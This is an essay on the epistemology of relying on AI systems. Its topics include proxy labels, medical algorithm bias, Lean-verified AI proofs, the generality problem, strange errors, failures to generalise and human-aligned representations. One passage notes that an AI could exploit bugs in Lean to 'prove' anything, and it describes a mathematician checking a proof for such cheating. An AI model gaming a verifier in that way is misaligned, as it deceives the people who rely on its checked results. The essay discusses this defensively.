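Suppose that 1,000 employees and 1,000 self-employed people apply for loans, and that 100 people in each group would default. Assessors label all the employees correctly. They also identify all 100 future defaulters among the self-employed, but because they distrust irregular incomes, they wrongly label 400 of the 900 good borrowers "high risk". The bank then trains a model on these labels. The model agrees with 95% of them, and this rate is the same for every kind of applicant and for correct and incorrect labels.

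If the bank tests the model against the assessors' labels, it will find that the model is 95% accurate for both groups. Measured against who would repay, the model is still 95% accurate for employees but only 59% accurate for the self-employed. It correctly labels 95 of the 100 self-employed defaulters and 475 of the 500 good borrowers whom the assessors approved. It also correctly labels 20 of the 400 good borrowers whom the assessors got wrong, because it happens to disagree with the assessors about them. In total, it labels 500 self-employed people "high risk", and only 95 of them would default.

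Over both groups, the model is 77% accurate about repayment. In general, if a model matches the label in a proportion *p* of cases, the label matches the target in a proportion *q*, and the model's disagreements with the label are equally common whether the label is right or wrong, then for a yes-or-no verdict:

accuracy on the target = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Here *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.8, which gives 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77. A model that copied the assessors perfectly would reach only 80%, and 60% for the self-employed, so the bank can't solve the problem by making the model better at predicting labels. The bank may not discover the problem, because the people it turns down never get a chance to repay.

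### Predicting cost instead of illness

Something similar happened to patients in American hospitals. Many health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such widely used algorithm, using its inputs, its scores and the later medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

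The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year, without any information about race, to predict the total cost of the patient's care in the next. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, the next year's care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

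When Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with illness, however, they found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. The reason was that hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this partly to barriers that poorer patients face in getting care, and partly to worse relationships between Black patients and the health system.

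To measure the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Yet each algorithm was reasonably good at predicting the other two outcomes, so someone looking only at overall accuracy might have thought the choice of label hardly mattered.

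The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the label to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same inputs and training process, and did not need to make the algorithm's internal categories more familiar.

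A strict reliabilist can explain what went wrong. The hospital had good evidence that a patient with a high score would be expensive, but much weaker evidence that a Black patient with a low score was fairly healthy. Courts face a similar problem when they treat rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending.

### When experts supply the correct answers

Hospitals that ask experts for the right answers may still be using proxy labels. Engineers call the answers they use for training and testing the "ground truth", but in medicine these are often doctors' opinions.

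For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing the radiology department of a large American hospital as it considered five AI tools. Its managers, most of whom were practising radiologists, chose tools with impressive published results. One tool estimated the maturity of children's bones from X-rays of their hands, and its developers had reported an accuracy of 0.989. The managers then ran their own pilot studies, and all five tools disappointed them. One manager was appalled to see that a tool for outlining brain tumours had included part of the patient's scalp.

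The managers at first blamed the tools, but they gradually began to doubt the labels as well. There was no external way to check a child's bone age, and radiologists who used different reference atlases could give different answers. "I have no idea how good we [experts] are," said one. For the mammogram tool, the experts in a study had labelled each image without seeing the patient's earlier scans, to make the comparison with the AI fair, though radiologists would consider that malpractice in their ordinary work.

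The mammogram tool's developers had tested it against biopsies, which are good evidence of cancer, and reported that it did better than radiologists. The hospital's pilot instead used one radiologist's opinion as the correct answer. If the tool detected a cancer that this radiologist missed, the pilot would have counted the detection as an error. Poor results in such a pilot could therefore be evidence against the tool, the radiologist or both, and the hospital could find out which only through biopsies or long-term follow-up.

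With bone age, the problem may be more fundamental than poor evidence. If two atlases define maturity differently, a tool could be accurate by one and inaccurate by the other, with no further fact about which atlas is correct. The hospital would have to choose a standard before it could assess the tool's reliability, because users can't expect an AI to match their target until they agree on one.

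The managers still went ahead with three tools, including one that moved urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue. They were willing to accept some false alarms from it because radiologists would still read every X-ray. Lebovitz and colleagues found that the managers were much less comfortable with the two breast cancer tools, whose benefits they couldn't establish.

### Could users learn the meaning from correlations?

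One might object that this worry about meaning is unnecessary, because users can learn from experience what an output predicts. People learned that storms follow a falling barometer without first knowing what the barometer measured. Similarly, a doctor who uses a risk score for long enough might notice which patients turn out to be ill and adjust her reading of the score, even if its developers mislabeled it.

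This is right in principle, and the gloobish patients are an example. But the doctor can learn that a score goes with illness only if she can tell who is ill without using the score. She therefore needs a concept of illness and a record of how often it accompanies the score. The objection does show that the developers need not have supplied the match, since users may discover one themselves, but a match must still exist.

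It can also be hard to tell which of two correlated things a score tracks. Cost and illness usually rise together, so for most patients the score could reflect either one. To find out which it tracks more closely, a doctor would have to compare patients who were equally ill but received different amounts of care, and she may see few such patients or not know which ones they are.

Obermeyer and colleagues test how well users manage this in practice. Doctors used information from medical records as well as the score to decide whether many of the patients should join the programme. If they had learned what the score left out, they should have picked the sicker patients among those with similar scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Choosing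 the patients the new algorithm predicted to be sickest would have produced 26.9%.

The test isn't perfect, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules and nobody had told the doctors to look for this problem. Still, they didn't learn to correct most of it through years of ordinary use. The researchers did learn from correlations what the score indicated, but they had tens of thousands of linked records and knew which label the developers had used. Users who want to learn an output's meaning from correlations probably need a proper study rather than experience alone.

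### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematics separates the target from the grounds more cleanly than medicine does. The program Lean can check that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so people can rely on a proof without following it themselves. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of the famous VP ≠ VNP conjecture, along with a version that Lean had checked. Anthropic's proof came as a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean (Faisal 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*).

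The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. To find the permanent, one picks a number from each row without using any column twice, multiplies the numbers, and adds up the results for every way of picking. The determinant is calculated the same way, except that some results are subtracted. Gil (2026) calculates in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* that a table containing the numbers 1 to 9 in order has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450. There are fast methods for finding the determinant of a large table, but the theorem implies that any method for finding the permanent using only addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

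Lean checks whether the proof establishes the theorem someone typed in, but it can't check whether this is the theorem mathematicians had in mind. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proofs, explains that people still have to make sure nobody has left out a condition or changed a definition. Suppose the formal definition of a method had accidentally allowed addition but not multiplication. No such method could find the permanent of even a two-by-two table, so Lean would correctly approve a trivial theorem.

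This is easier to rule out for some theorems than for others. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Claude's Lean proof of it is more than 13 million lines long, but the statement fits on one line. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a program confirmed that this statement was the same as the one in Mathlib, the library that Lean's users share. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating, since people had recently found bugs in Lean that could in theory let an AI "prove" anything. He had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, which left about 100 lines.

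Theorems about computation take more work, because even their basic terms need long definitions. The blog Computational Complexity (June 2026) called the subject "very messy to formulate technically" and advised readers not to attempt the related P ≠ NP problem in Lean. That problem remains open, but one Lean package, Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean*, offers a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP. The proof rests on two added axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Mintpath describes these as classical results, but Lean verifies only that the conclusion follows if they are true, so a reader would have to check that both are true exactly as written.

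The organisers of Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems review each new problem before accepting it, and software verifies the solutions. Someone who understands the statement can then rely on a proof they could not hope to follow. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson posted a talk announcement that described OpenAI's write-up of another major proof, that of the Unique Games Conjecture, as hard for human mathematicians to read, but the announcement states the conjecture itself in one sentence.

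Readers can misunderstand even a perfect formal statement. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) warns that the new theorem doesn't also settle P ≠ NP. The theorem is about methods restricted to addition and multiplication, while an ordinary computer can manipulate 0s and 1s in any way, which might allow shortcuts that those methods don't. A reader who took the theorem to rule out such shortcuts would be relying on a claim that the proof, though flawless, doesn't establish.

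## Whether a good record covers the next case

A record can be about the right target and still leave the doctor unsure about her current patient, who was not among the 10,000. She has to assume that what held for those patients holds for this one too. Reliabilists need this assumption as much as anyone, because how often a process gets things right depends on which cases you count.

### Which record counts

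Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of her window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. Her belief is obviously justified, and a reliabilist would explain this by the reliability of the process that produced it. But the particular chain of events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and this chain belongs to many types. Smith formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also identified a maple by its distinctive leaves, which is more reliable. And because the window pane is solid, she also identified a tree's species from behind a solid obstruction, which is usually an unreliable thing to do. Philosophers call the task of choosing the right type the generality problem.

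The hospital has the same problem. Suppose 500 of its 10,000 test scans came from a portable machine, and the model was right about only 400 of them (80%) but about 9,300 of the other 9,500 (nearly 98%). If the next patient's scan comes from the portable machine, 80% seems a better guide than the overall 97%. But the doctor could keep dividing the scans into narrower types. Perhaps 20 of the 500 came from women under 40, and the model was right about 11 of those, but 20 cases are too few for a good estimate. The narrowest type contains this patient alone. The model's reliability there is 100% or 0%, depending on whether its verdict is correct, which is what she wanted to find out.

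Conee and Feldman think a solution must choose types on principle, and the reliability of those types must fit how justified the resulting beliefs seem. They compare choosing types case by case to a theory that horses win races by being "the suitable type", where the theorist decides what is suitable after seeing which horse won. The solution also must not covertly rely on a rival theory, for example by sorting beliefs by whether they are based on good or bad evidence. They consider common sense, science and conversational context as sources of the right types, and call the prospects "worse than bleak".

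Anyone who uses statistics about a group to judge one person faces a similar choice, so the problem isn't unique to reliabilists. Understanding can help with the choice. A doctor who knows that portable machines take blurrier pictures has a reason to divide the record by machine rather than by day of the week.

Someone also has to choose the period over which to measure reliability. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, gives the example of storm forecasting, which has improved with better instruments but could get worse if the climate becomes more erratic. Suppose the hospital changes its scanners, and the model is then right about 800 of the next 1,000 patients. Its overall record is now 10,500 out of 11,000, or just over 95%, but its recent record is 80%. Frise argues that no way of fixing the period gives reliabilists acceptable results. The doctor should clearly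 use the recent figure here, but last week's figure would be even more recent and might rest on only a dozen patients. Narrowing the period, like narrowing the type, makes the evidence more relevant but leaves less of it.

### Reliable over some inputs and unreliable over all

An AI system's reliability can range from excellent to terrible depending on the cases it is given. Most possible grids of coloured dots look like static, but a typical image classifier will label them anyway. Classifiers can also fail on realistic pictures. Alcorn and colleagues (2019), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rotated computer models of familiar objects and found that classifiers of the time got 97% of the possible poses wrong. One mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. People could still sensibly rely on the same classifiers to recognise upright buses.

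*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, summarises a solution that the philosopher Stefan Buijsman proposed in 2023. He measures a system's reliability over a local range of cases similar to the present one, rather than over every input the system could receive. The range must be large enough that the system's success within it is not an accident.

Buijsman restricts the range to cases with similar inputs and beliefs with similar content. If a classifier recognises teapots well and computer screens badly, someone who reads "teapot" should consult its record with teapots, including any it missed. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) shows why similar inputs matter. It tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female, and the highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. On the local view, a user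 could be justified in believing such a program about a lighter-skinned man but not about a darker-skinned woman.

We have to select the range of cases by similarity before counting the successes. If the range were simply wherever the system succeeds, someone who adds when asked to multiply would have a perfectly reliable method for a range containing only 2 × 2. Selecting by similarity partly meets the demand for a principle, because we choose the cases before knowing the results. But we still have to explain what "similar" means.

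### Similar by whose standard?

One could measure similarity with a formula. If a model uses a few numbers about each patient, the simplest method is to take the difference between two patients on each number, divide it by how much that number typically varies, and add up the results:

distance = |*x*₁ − *y*₁| / *s*₁ + |*x*₂ − *y*₂| / *s*₂ + …

Here *x* and *y* are the two patients' values for a measurement, and *s* is that measurement's typical spread. If two patients differ by 10 years in age, where the spread is 20, and by 10 points in blood pressure, where the spread is 10, the distance between them is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

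Comparing pixel values is a poor way to judge whether a new image is similar to earlier ones. Shifting a chest scan slightly to the left changes almost every pixel value but makes no difference to a doctor, while painting out a small nodule changes very few and could change the diagnosis. So somebody has to decide which differences matter when judging whether a new scan is similar to the earlier ones.

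The doctor can judge by eye whether a new scan resembles the old ones, but can miss differences that affect the model, such as the make of scanner. Another option is to use the model's internal standard of similarity. The model will probably give the same verdict on scans it treats as alike, but that verdict may be wrong. The classifier that learned to call snow "wolf" would treat a husky in snow as very similar to a wolf in snow. The record applies to a new case only if that case resembles the old ones both in how the model handles it and in how the verdict relates to the facts, which neither the doctor nor the model can guarantee alone.

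In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman found a deeper problem with similarity. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. These observations fit the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be grue, and therefore blue, just as well as the prediction that they will be green. So it's unclear why the observations support the prediction that they will be green.

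We can do the same to a track record. Call a verdict "trulse" if the model gives it before midnight tonight and it is true, or gives it later and it is false. In the hospital's test, 97% of the verdicts were true, and the same 97% were trulse. If past success were all that mattered, the doctor should expect 97% of tomorrow's verdicts to be true and 97% to be trulse. Both can't happen, because any trulse verdict given tomorrow will be false.

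Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. His word "bleen", the reverse of "grue", applies to things examined before the date if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. People who grew up with these two words would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a history of use in successful predictions, such as "green", which he called entrenched.

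Entrenchment is a fact about human practice, so it may seem to support defenders of shared concepts. We use our own categories to predict from the record how a model will judge new cases, while the model judges them using whatever categories it learned in training. Models have in fact diverged from our categories, whereas no emerald has ever turned blue. In the wolf classifier's training pictures, wolves appeared with snowy backgrounds, so the classifier could have learned to detect either one. People who saw its correct answers assumed that it had learned the category they would have learned.

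I think the argument supports a weaker claim, that the doctor needs sensible categories to describe what the record covers, but the model doesn't have to use them internally. Tests can rule out particular rivals, such as snow in the case of the wolf classifier, but some grue-like rival will always fit every test people have run. We rarely worry about such rivals with human experts, because we assume that people with brains and upbringings like ours will treat new cases as we would. Where that assumption is correct, shared standards of similarity rule out many rivals at once that testers would otherwise have to rule out one by one.

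### Strange errors

People can usually see how someone else came to make a mistake. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that AI mistakes can be different. They call an error strange when it results from a difference in the input that people wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant, and when the answer would strike anyone who knew the truth as radically wrong. For example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Ordinary, unaltered photographs can also cause strange errors.

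Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who thinks a patient is eligible for chemotherapy and an AI that judges her ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the AI in 990. A reliabilist who looks only at these totals must say that the AI's verdict is better justified.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs use an example from Paul Humphreys to argue that the nature and size of errors matter as well as their number. A man called Roger looks at photographs and is nearly always right about which ones show cubes. But when he does get a cube wrong, he calls it something like a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such a mistake should shake our confidence in Roger's other answers, even though it hardly affects his score. With human experts, we can consider only the number of errors because we already know what sort of mistakes people make.

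Reliabilists can explain much of this through the choice of cases. Suppose oncologists can recognise 200 of the 1,000 cases as hard, and the oncologist made 45 of her 50 errors in those cases. She was right in 795 of the 800 easy cases, or 99.4%. The AI made 8 of its 10 errors in easy cases and 2 in hard ones, so it was right 99% of the time in both groups. If the errors are independent within each group, the AI is right in about 84% of all disagreements, but that figure is about 97% for hard cases and only 38% for easy ones. If this patient's case is easy, the doctor should side with the oncologist, despite her worse overall record.

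So strange errors matter to warrant partly because they make it hard to tell which cases a record covers. They also matter to action, since a radically wrong diagnosis may lead to much more harmful treatment than a near miss. Both points apply more to some systems than to others. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a model with only two possible answers, like the hospital's, can be radically wrong. Their medical example is a system that chooses among hundreds of neurological conditions and mistakes a brain tumour for meningitis. The hospital's model could still return "no cancer" because of a detail nobody can see.

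Humphreys suggested limiting strangeness, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider making this a condition of using a model. Experts would judge how far apart different answers are, placing an elephant close to a hippopotamus and a cube far from both. They would set a maximum distance, δ, and approve a model only if no input leads to an answer further than δ from the truth. This would require a kind of conceptual match, because human judgments of similarity would define δ, but it wouldn't require the model's grounds to be familiar.

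Rathkopf and Heinrichs raise two difficulties. Nobody can check every input, so people can never be certain that a model satisfies the condition. The rule would also probably exclude some strange but accurate models in favour of tamer ones that make more mistakes. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, a strange model makes 10 errors, one of them radical, and a tame model makes 30 ordinary errors. The tame model does less harm only if the radical error is more than 21 times as bad as an ordinary one. That may be true of a fatal overdose but not of a misdiagnosis that the next blood test would correct.

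### What a thousand clean tests establish

Statistics can put an upper bound on how often severe errors occur, though they can't provide certainty. If a model makes a severe error in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.003 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 5%. So a hospital that sees no severe errors in 1,000 tests can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%. At 0.3%, the model would make about 300 severe errors in 100,000 patients.

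Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But to bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 tests without a severe error.

No oncologist has passed 300,000 tests either, but what we know about people in general makes up for some of the missing tests. With an unfamiliar model, we have to rely more on the test results.

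These limits also assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. Grote and colleagues explain how machine learning researchers try to get an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy. They train the model on one part of their data and set another part aside until the end. If they look at that part while still choosing between models, they may pick one that happens to suit it, and its score will be too high. When they follow this procedure, a test on 10,000 cases gives the hospital's 97% a margin of error of only about a third of a percentage point.

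That precision applies to patients from the same population as the test patients. Grote and colleagues note that the standard theory guarantees nothing about a different population, such as the patients of another hospital. Testing more patients from the original population would shrink the margin of error but would not make the figure any more relevant to the other hospital's patients.

### Records that did not carry over

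*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project from the 1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a more readable model trained on the same data had learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned the same rule, and perhaps other dangerous ones that nobody had found.

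A larger test on past patients would not have revealed this problem, because the model's predictions about them were correct. But that record depended on hospitals admitting asthma patients, and hospitals that acted on the model might have sent them home. People discovered the danger by reading a rule and knowing enough medicine to ask why it held. This is the best real example here of what understanding can add to a track record. Somebody had to understand the grounds for the model's predictions before hospitals used it, but not every doctor who later relied on it would have needed to.

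Models can also learn a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Grote and colleagues mention models that classify diseases using annotations in the margins of medical images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) studied X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A network could tell images from these two systems apart with more than 99.9% accuracy, and knowing the system was enough to make a fairly good guess about pneumonia.

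Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in images from two hospital systems. On other images from the same systems, its AUC (the chance that it scored a random image with pneumonia above a random one without) was 0.931. On images from a third system, its AUC fell to 0.815. Ranking the first two systems' images by where they came from, without looking for disease, would have achieved an AUC of 0.861.

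The third case is a commercial model from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, that warns hospitals about sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert level the study examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

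Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model when the Michigan team found that its reported performance hadn't carried over to their patients. To discover this, they needed their own patients' outcomes and a definition of sepsis, but not an understanding of the grounds for the model's predictions. So the case counts against relying on a record from somewhere else, but it also shows that reliabilists can detect the problem.

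### Do human-like models cope better with new cases?

If a model treated cases as similar when people do, a doctor's sense that a new patient resembles earlier ones should be a better guide to whether the model's record applies. Researchers have tested a version of this idea with everyday pictures. They ask people which pictures are most alike and compare the answers with the distances between the model's internal representations of the same pictures. They call the amount of agreement representational alignment.

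*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human judgments. It tested the models on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because most classifiers mislabel them. By one measure of alignment, the five most human-like models classified 59.9% of the photographs correctly, the five least human-like 30.9%, and the five closest to average alignment only 10.3%.

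Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted a U-shaped pattern of this kind for learning from few examples. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as whether it is more like a cat or a truck. If teacher and learner disagree about a proportion ε of such questions, each answer carries this much useful information, in bits:

*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

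When they disagree 10% of the time, *C* is about 0.53, so the learner needs nearly twice as many answers as with perfect agreement. At 30% she needs more than eight times as many, and at 50% the answers are useless. But at 90% *C* is back to 0.53, because a learner who knows most answers are reversed can reverse them again. Bertha's friends could likewise learn about deer from her if they knew she always called a deer a horse.

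The experiment fits the theory less neatly than it seems to. The theory's low point is at 50% disagreement, but the experiment's was near the average of the models tested, and these need not be the same. Alignment also predicted only about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from a single example. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is often sufficient for good performance but not necessary. The claim that it isn't necessary is safer, since some of the least human-like models did well.

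Comparing existing models can't establish that alignment causes robustness, because the models differ in many other ways. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, therefore changed the models. They first adjusted a large model to predict which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out. They then used it to generate many more such judgments and trained other models to match them. Before this training, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them near other animals.

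The retrained models also performed better on tasks unrelated to picking the odd one out. When they had to learn categories from one example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Google DeepMind (2025) described the version published in *Nature* as a step towards more trustworthy AI. This is the best evidence so far that making a model more human-like can make its past performance a better guide to new cases. But 8 of the 40 comparisons showed no improvement, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgment has flaws that a technical system might do better not to copy.

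Later studies are more mixed. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) finds that vision models that generalise better also resemble activity in the human visual cortex more closely. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), however, cites earlier work in which larger models did better on unfamiliar pictures but still didn't make the same mistakes as people.

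The link is weaker when someone is trying to fool the model. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) attacked 118 models with tiny changes to images and compared the results with the models' scores on 106 benchmarks. Average similarity to brain activity explained at most 13% of the variation in how well the models resisted the attacks. Average similarity to human behaviour explained about 7%, and only for the weakest attacks.

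Training a model to resist adversarial attacks doesn't make it human-like. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers trained this way. They generated 1,008 images, each of which made two of the classifiers give different answers with high confidence, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. People agreed with each classifier between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, but their choices matched the majority of the other participants at least 85% of the time.

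Because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, exactly one of them agreed with each person, and their average agreement had to be 50%. The informative result is that none of the four stood out as more human-like than its rivals. Seventeen other robust models, which played no part in making the images, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 were not noticeably more human-like.

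Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer an explanation of why models are so easy to fool. They estimated in how many independent directions the images that a network confidently calls a cat can vary. For small images made up of 3,072 numbers, they found about 3,060 directions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of cats. The network's category therefore includes a vast number of images that look like static to people, and a small change would turn almost any picture into one that the network calls a cat. Across 18 networks, those with fewer directions were harder to fool.

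The contrast with human concepts is probably less extreme than it looks from these numbers. People still recognise a cat in a photograph with a little static over it, so the images they would call cats vary in many more ways than cat photographs do. But the result helps explain how a classifier can do very well on ordinary photographs and very badly across all possible images.

None of these experiments used medical scans. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that alignment predicted less for pictures of clothing than for everyday objects, and less again for handwritten digits. They add that human representations may not help at all with problems such as protein folding. Grouping lung scans as an untrained person would is unlikely to make a model better at judging whether they show cancer.

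### Wider tests, monitoring and alarms

Reliabilists can accept that similarity matters but deny that the model has to share our standard of it. Grote and colleagues describe how defenders of computational reliabilism make this case, arguing that users may not need to know how a model works inside if developers test it on data that represent the patients it will be used for and hospitals put suitable checks around it.

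Wider testing means varying whatever might matter, such as the hospital, the make of scanner and the patient's position. It would have exposed the pneumonia model's shortcut and the weakness of Epic's model before hospitals relied on either model. It also gives the doctor a description of the cases the record covers, for example adults with no recent lung surgery, scanned on one of four machines. She applies this description with her own concepts, and the model doesn't need to have any of them.

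A second program can look for unfamiliar inputs. In the hospital's original figures, 500 scans came from the portable machine and 9,500 did not. Suppose the program flags 400 of the portable scans and 190 of the others, and radiologists read these 590 without the model. The model makes about 216 errors on the remaining 9,410, so its accuracy there is about 97.7%. More importantly, a doctor who gets an unflagged verdict no longer has to worry much that her patient belongs to the group where the model is right only 80% of the time, because only 100 of the 9,410 unflagged scans come from that group.

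A program that flags unfamiliar cases needs its own standard of similarity, which can also fail. If it was trained on hundreds of pictures of wolves in snow, it might not flag a picture of a husky in snow. But people can test this program as they test the model, by giving it scans they know to be unusual and counting how many it flags.

Monitoring detects changes that happen after testing, but it detects some errors much sooner than others. If the model returns "cancer" and the biopsy finds none, the hospital learns of the mistake within days. If the model returns "no cancer", there may be no biopsy, and a missed tumour may go undetected for a year. The hospital can shorten the delay by giving follow-up scans to a random sample of patients the model has cleared.

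Most of these defences would have missed the asthma rule. The patients were familiar, the predictions were accurate, and tests at other hospitals that treated asthma in the same way would have confirmed them. Monitoring, or a trial in which hospitals acted on the predictions, could have exposed the rule, but only after some patients who needed intensive care had been sent home. When learning from errors puts patients in such danger, hospitals have a strong reason to have someone inspect the basis for a model's predictions before using it, even if a track record could eventually have revealed the same problem.

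## Medical tools that detect what doctors cannot see

Doctors could recognise few of the features that some medical models rely on. Researchers have tested several of these models in large randomised trials, and some of them helped. This is the hardest evidence to explain for anyone who thinks we are warranted in relying on an AI's judgment only if its grounds match ours.

### Estimating the heart's pumping from its electrical signals

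An electrocardiogram (ECG) is quick and cheap, but it records only the heart's electrical signals, not how well the heart pumps. Doctors measure pumping with an ultrasound scan, which gives the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that leaves with each beat. People with a low ejection fraction, here 50% or less, can benefit from treatment before they feel ill, but doctors don't routinely scan people without symptoms.

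*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that estimates the ejection fraction from an ECG alone. Its developers paired a large number of old ECGs with ultrasound results and trained the network to predict the ultrasound result from the ECG. In a test on ECGs they had held back, it flagged 72.4% of the patients with a low ejection fraction and 10.9% of the others.

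The network has the right target because ultrasound supplied the answers it was trained on, but the basis for its judgments is unclear. Cardiologists know some ECG features that often accompany a weak heart, but they can't read the ejection fraction off a trace. Wilkinson (2026), in *'Superhuman' AI tool could fast-track heart disease diagnosis from a routine ECG*, reports that a newer tool from Imperial College London detects signs of heart failure that the human eye can't.

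*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) describes EAGLE, the best-known trial of such a network. Researchers randomly assigned 120 American primary care teams either to receive the network's results or to work as usual. Their 22,641 adult patients had ECGs as part of ordinary care. Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of the patients whose teams received the results and 1.6% of the others, a difference of five patients in every 1,000. The two groups had ultrasound scans at nearly the same rate (19.2% and 18.2%).

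The network flagged about 6% of patients in each group, but only one group of doctors was told. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, those doctors got an email suggesting a scan, and more emails if they neither ordered one nor explained why not. They scanned 49.6% of their flagged patients and diagnosed 19.5%, compared with 38.1% and 14.5% in the other group.

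Tsai's team ran a similar trial with 13,631 hospital inpatients in Taiwan who were not under the care of heart specialists. Alerts raised new diagnoses within 30 days from 1.1% to 1.5%. When doctors saw the alert, they scanned 231 of 629 flagged patients (37%) and found a low ejection fraction in 79. Without it, they scanned a larger share, 248 of 583 (43%), but found a low ejection fraction in 50.

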